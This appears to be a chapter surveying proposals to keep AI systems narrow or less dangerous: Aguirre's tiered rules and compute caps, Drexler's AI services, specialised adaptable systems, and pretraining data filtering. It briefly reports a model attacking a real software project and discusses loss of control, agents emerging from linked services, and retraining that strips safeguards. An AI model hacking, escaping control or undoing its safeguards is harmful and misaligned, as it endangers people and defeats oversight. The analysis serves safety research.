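In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes AI systems by three properties. Autonomy is the ability to act without much human oversight. Generality is the ability to do a wide range of tasks, including new ones the system can learn. Intelligence is competence, which he counts as strong when a system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. AlphaFold is strong only in intelligence, a self-driving car mainly in autonomy, and GPT-4 only in generality. Aguirre thinks people can manage such systems. He wants to restrict systems that are strong in all three, because they could replace people outright and might later become too capable for anyone to control.

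His proposed rules become stricter with each added property. Many require a safety case, a documented, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for its intended use.

| System | Before training | Before release |
|---|---|---|
| Weak in all three | Nothing | Nothing |
| Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly a safety case, depending on the use |
| Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
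| Strong in all three | An approved safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees a limit on the risk, and an off switch that nobody can remove |
| Above a computing limit | Banned | Banned |

So a system with only two strong properties would still face a fair amount of regulation. Aguirre would also put an expert virology system in a higher tier than its properties alone warrant, even if it were narrow and only answered questions.

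The computing limits are 10²⁷ operations for training a model and 10²⁰ operations a second for running it. By early 2025, the largest models had taken about 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations to train. Aguirre intends the limits to block vastly superhuman systems, but admits they are too blunt to stop less extreme systems from doing serious damage. For those systems he relies on the tiers and liability. The developer of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if the developer had not been careless, and grossly negligent executives would be personally liable. A developer could return to ordinary liability by showing that its system was weak, narrow, passive or reliably controllable. Legislators could pass such a law quickly, because it wouldn't need detailed technical standards first.

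The scheme's main difficulty is that the properties are hard to separate. Aguirre notes that greatly increasing one tends to increase the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. He therefore counts a system as autonomous if someone could easily make it so. Developers routinely make language models autonomous by giving them tools and letting them work through long tasks. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that only humans had the full combination. By his definitions, the leading models of late 2026 probably have it too, since Mythos 5 is general, highly skilled at hacking and able to work unsupervised for long periods. His rules would now have to apply to products that people already use, which is politically harder than preventing new ones.

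Mythos 5's attack on a real software project also shows that narrowness is a limited safeguard, since a system that could only hack might have made the same attack. Narrowness would stop a Go program from contacting its opponent outside the game, but it would not prevent harm within the domain a system was built for.

### Many services instead of one agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, would limit the tasks of each AI system but not the range of abilities across all systems. He imagines a large collection of AI services that each do a bounded job, such as translating a text or designing a part. Complicated products would combine several services. For example, a self-driving car that takes spoken instructions needs separate components for vision, planning and speech. Some services would build new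 services, so the collection could keep growing.

Drexler also suggests how such a collection could find the right service for a task. A program turns a description of the task into a long list of numbers, t, and does the same for each service, s. It then picks the service for which

similarity = cos(t, s)

is highest. If no service is similar enough, the program passes the task to a service that can train a new specialist, which takes longer. The online retailer Alibaba uses a similar method to recommend products from a catalogue of billions of items.

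Drexler says that the assembled services would themselves be a general intelligence, and that "comprehensive" in his term "comprehensive AI services" means the same as "general" in "artificial general intelligence". But the collection would have no single agent pursuing its own goals across every field. Developers could test each service separately, choose what information it receives, clear its memory between jobs, and have independently built services check each other's work. A translation service could know a great deal about the world and still only translate. Drexler therefore accepts the argument's claim that AI will master many fields, and tries to prevent the loss of control that is supposed to follow.

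Drexler's forecast of how developers would build general ability has held up less well than his advice. He expected them to assemble it from specialised parts and saw little benefit in combining many functions in one system. Instead, pretraining gave single models most of those functions at once. People still use language models much as he described, with one copy translating a contract while another fixes a program. But the copy translating the contract could also fix the program, so only its instructions and its access to tools limit it to its task.

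Testing the parts is also much easier than testing their combinations. A collection of 100 services has 161,700 possible groups of three. Drexler warns that linked services might begin to behave like an agent even though nobody designed them to, and that there is "no bright line" between safe services and unsafe agents. He calls for research into when this would happen.

### Specialists that learn quickly

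In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) recommend specialised AI systems, such as separate ones for protein folding and laundry, because they expect such systems to perform better. The paper does not argue that they would be safer. It builds on co-author Yann LeCun's view that human intelligence is specialised, which Hassabis disputes.

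Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a developer with a fixed amount of computing power should get a better protein model by spending all of it on proteins than by dividing it among many tasks. Training on several tasks can help if they share some structure, but it can hurt if they compete for the same weights. Goldfeder and colleagues also point out that some large language models already send each piece of text to a few specialised parts of the network, which they take as a sign that even apparently general systems work best through specialisation. This is weak evidence for building separate systems, though, because developers train all those parts together as one model.

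They propose that researchers aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence" instead of general intelligence. Such a system could learn to beat people at any task people can do, and could learn useful tasks they can't. Researchers would measure this ability by how fast the system learns new skills, because a list of skills to test would never end. For the most demanding uses, such as medicine, they would combine the strongest specialist systems and engineer the coordination between them.

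This goal is close to what proponents of the catastrophe argument fear. A system that can quickly learn to outdo people at any useful task doesn't need to start with mastery of many fields. It would be strongly general by Aguirre's definition, which includes a significant ability to learn new tasks. The proposal would limit risk only if developers separated learning from use, for instance by keeping the adaptable system in a laboratory and releasing specialized systems that could no longer learn. Drexler similarly separates the systems that develop services from the services themselves. The system in the laboratory would still need strong safeguards.

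### Could specialists compete?

General systems have often overtaken specialised ones. The computer scientist Rich Sutton described a related pattern, which he called the "bitter lesson", in which methods that use growing computing power well tend to beat methods that depend on experts' knowledge of a field. Goldfeder and colleagues agree with Sutton but think his lesson is compatible with specialisation. They argue that developers may need to know less and less about proteins to build a good protein model, but that the model will still benefit from working only on proteins.

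The evidence favors narrow systems for some kinds of work and general systems for others. AlphaFold used about a hundred-thousandth of the computing power of GPT-4, according to Aguirre, and it is far better at predicting the shapes of proteins. But a general-purpose model disproved the unit distance conjecture, and the model that Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained on six fields did about as well as specialists. Some tasks also need broader knowledge than they seem to. Aguirre notes that a fairly small system can drive a car tolerably well, but that driving safely enough for public roads takes extensive knowledge of the world.

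Even if narrow systems perform well, someone can combine them. A criminal could use one system to find a weakness in a bank's software and another to write a convincing message to its staff. A person combining systems works at human speed and has to understand at least roughly what each one is for. Those limits disappear if another AI system coordinates them instead. Aguirre would allow such combinations only where people could monitor and understand how the parts worked together.

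Drexler replies that a coordinator needs little of the specialists' knowledge, just as a chemical plant's manager needn't know all the chemistry. That seems right for routine work, but a discovery that joins two fields may require detailed knowledge of both in one place. A collection of specialists might therefore run a factory well and still miss many of the connections that a general model would find. Keeping systems narrow would then prevent some valuable discoveries, but also close off some of the unexpected routes to power that worry proponents of the argument.

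Buyers and investors also want breadth. A company with a general system can enter every industry at once, and Aguirre says it stands to gain a significant share of the world's $100 trillion in annual output. Drexler thinks customers want results and don't care whether one agent produces them, so a collection of services behind a single interface could satisfy them. That works for someone who wants a translation or a spacecraft design, but less well for someone who wants a system to go out and make as much money as it can by any legal means, and Drexler concedes that people may well build such agents. Aguirre proposes using liability to make the dangerous combination expensive. That could discourage companies, but it would have less effect on a government that wanted a general system for its armed forces.

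Aguirre accepts that his plan would delay some medical advances, and calls this a real drawback. He argues that people can still build general systems later, once they know how to make them safe, but may not get a second chance if they rush. This argument is strongest if the risk of catastrophe is high and researchers would use the extra time well. However, some patients with fatal diseases could die before the delayed treatments arrive.

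### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A more limited proposal is to keep the model general but remove one hazardous subject from its training text. This would mainly make the model less useful to people who want to do harm, though it would also deprive a misaligned system of some options. This removal matters most for open-weight models, because developers can't recall a model once people have downloaded it, and anyone can retrain it to undo its safeguards.

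O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Deep Ignorance*. They trained several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological threats. The strict version of their filter dropped every document that contained at least two terms from a list, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9.4% in a shorter final stage. In a milder version, a second program checked the documents caught in the final stage and restored the harmless ones, so that stage lost only 5%. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

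The usual test uses multiple-choice biology questions with four options, and always picking the longest answer gets 46% of them right. The researchers therefore removed questions that other models could guess from the options alone. They also ran a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The researchers found no loss of ability in unrelated subjects.

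The filtered models also resisted retraining. The researchers trained them for a further 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens of the kind of text the filter had removed. Older safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps. One of these, circuit breaking, scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material. It quickly stopped working even when the researchers retrained the model on harmless Wikipedia text. The same retraining did not restore the knowledge that filtering had kept out.

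But a model that lacks a fact can still use it when someone supplies it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions and gave the models a passage containing each answer, and the filtered models did well. Circuit breaking gave some protection against this, so it complements filtering, but no defence held up when the researchers combined retraining with supplied passages. They point out that a model adds little if its user could have looked the information up. This weakness could be useful for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, because the developer could give trusted scientists a database of sensitive material and keep it from everyone else.

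Models can also sometimes infer omitted facts from evidence scattered through the rest of their training text, as *Connecting the Dots* (2024) reports.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) explains that a loose filter on training data lets dangerous text through, while a strict one removes text that the model needs for other subjects. To remove a model's knowledge of biology, for example, a developer might also have to drop articles on medicine and chemistry. The paper proposes steering the unwanted knowledge into a particular set of weights during training, then erasing those weights. In tests on Wikipedia, this method removed more knowledge of biology than filtering did for the same loss of other knowledge, and it was less affected by wrongly labelled text.

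Filtering can also lose less useful material if it removes individual tokens and keeps the rest of the document. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject and found that this worked better than removing whole documents. Token filtering was also more effective in larger models. The largest filtered model did only as well on medicine as an unfiltered model trained with about 7,000 times less computing power. This is encouraging because a method that became less effective as models grew would be of little use for the most capable ones.

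In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (November 2026) filtered out medical text, then interrupted ordinary pretraining with steps that made the model worse at predicting such text. Bringing a model with a billion weights up to the level of an unfiltered one then took over 20 times as much medical text as after filtering alone. That is a large improvement, but the model was very small, and nobody has shown that it carries over to a leading model.

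Researchers have improved targeted filters faster than developers have adopted them. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes filters for personal data and sexual content, and leaves filters for other specific harms to the future. Cost may be one reason. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes filtering as effective against some unwanted abilities, but lists high costs, errors and damage to data quality among the difficulties.

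Filtering also works better for some dangers than for others. Detailed knowledge of viruses appears mostly in specialist papers, which a program can recognise. Manipulation appears in novels, histories and advice columns, and a model trained without that material would probably understand people poorly. Removing what a model needs for hacking would also remove much of what makes it good at programming.

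### What each proposal would need

Aguirre's scheme needs a reliable way to measure how easily someone could make a passive system autonomous. It also needs an agreement that includes at least the United States and China. Enforcement might be practical, because only a few companies make advanced AI chips and the machines that produce them. The limits would have to keep falling, however. For image recognition, the computation needed for a given performance has shrunk about 2.5-fold a year. If the same held for general models, then after five years a developer could match the best model allowed today with only

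10²⁷ ÷ 2.5⁵ ≈ 10²⁵ operations

which is about half of what GPT-4 took. Regulators would have to cut the limit a hundredfold just to hold ability where it was.

Drexler's services need a coordinator with limited powers and an understandable record of what the services pass to one another. They also need a law or agreement against open-ended agents, similar to Aguirre's restriction. Drexler expects somebody to build a general agent unless others actively prevent it, and his services would make building one easier.

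The proposal by Goldfeder and colleagues would improve safety only if developers decided which skills an adaptable system may learn and stopped it from learning others after release. The paper does not specify what makes a task useful enough to learn, and someone else would have to work out what makes one too dangerous.

Filtering training data requires accurate labels, tests on models as large as the leading ones, and control over what people and search tools can feed to a model later. Developers also have to know in advance which subjects are dangerous. They can ask virologists about viruses, but nobody can list every ordinary fact that a general system might find a harmful use for.
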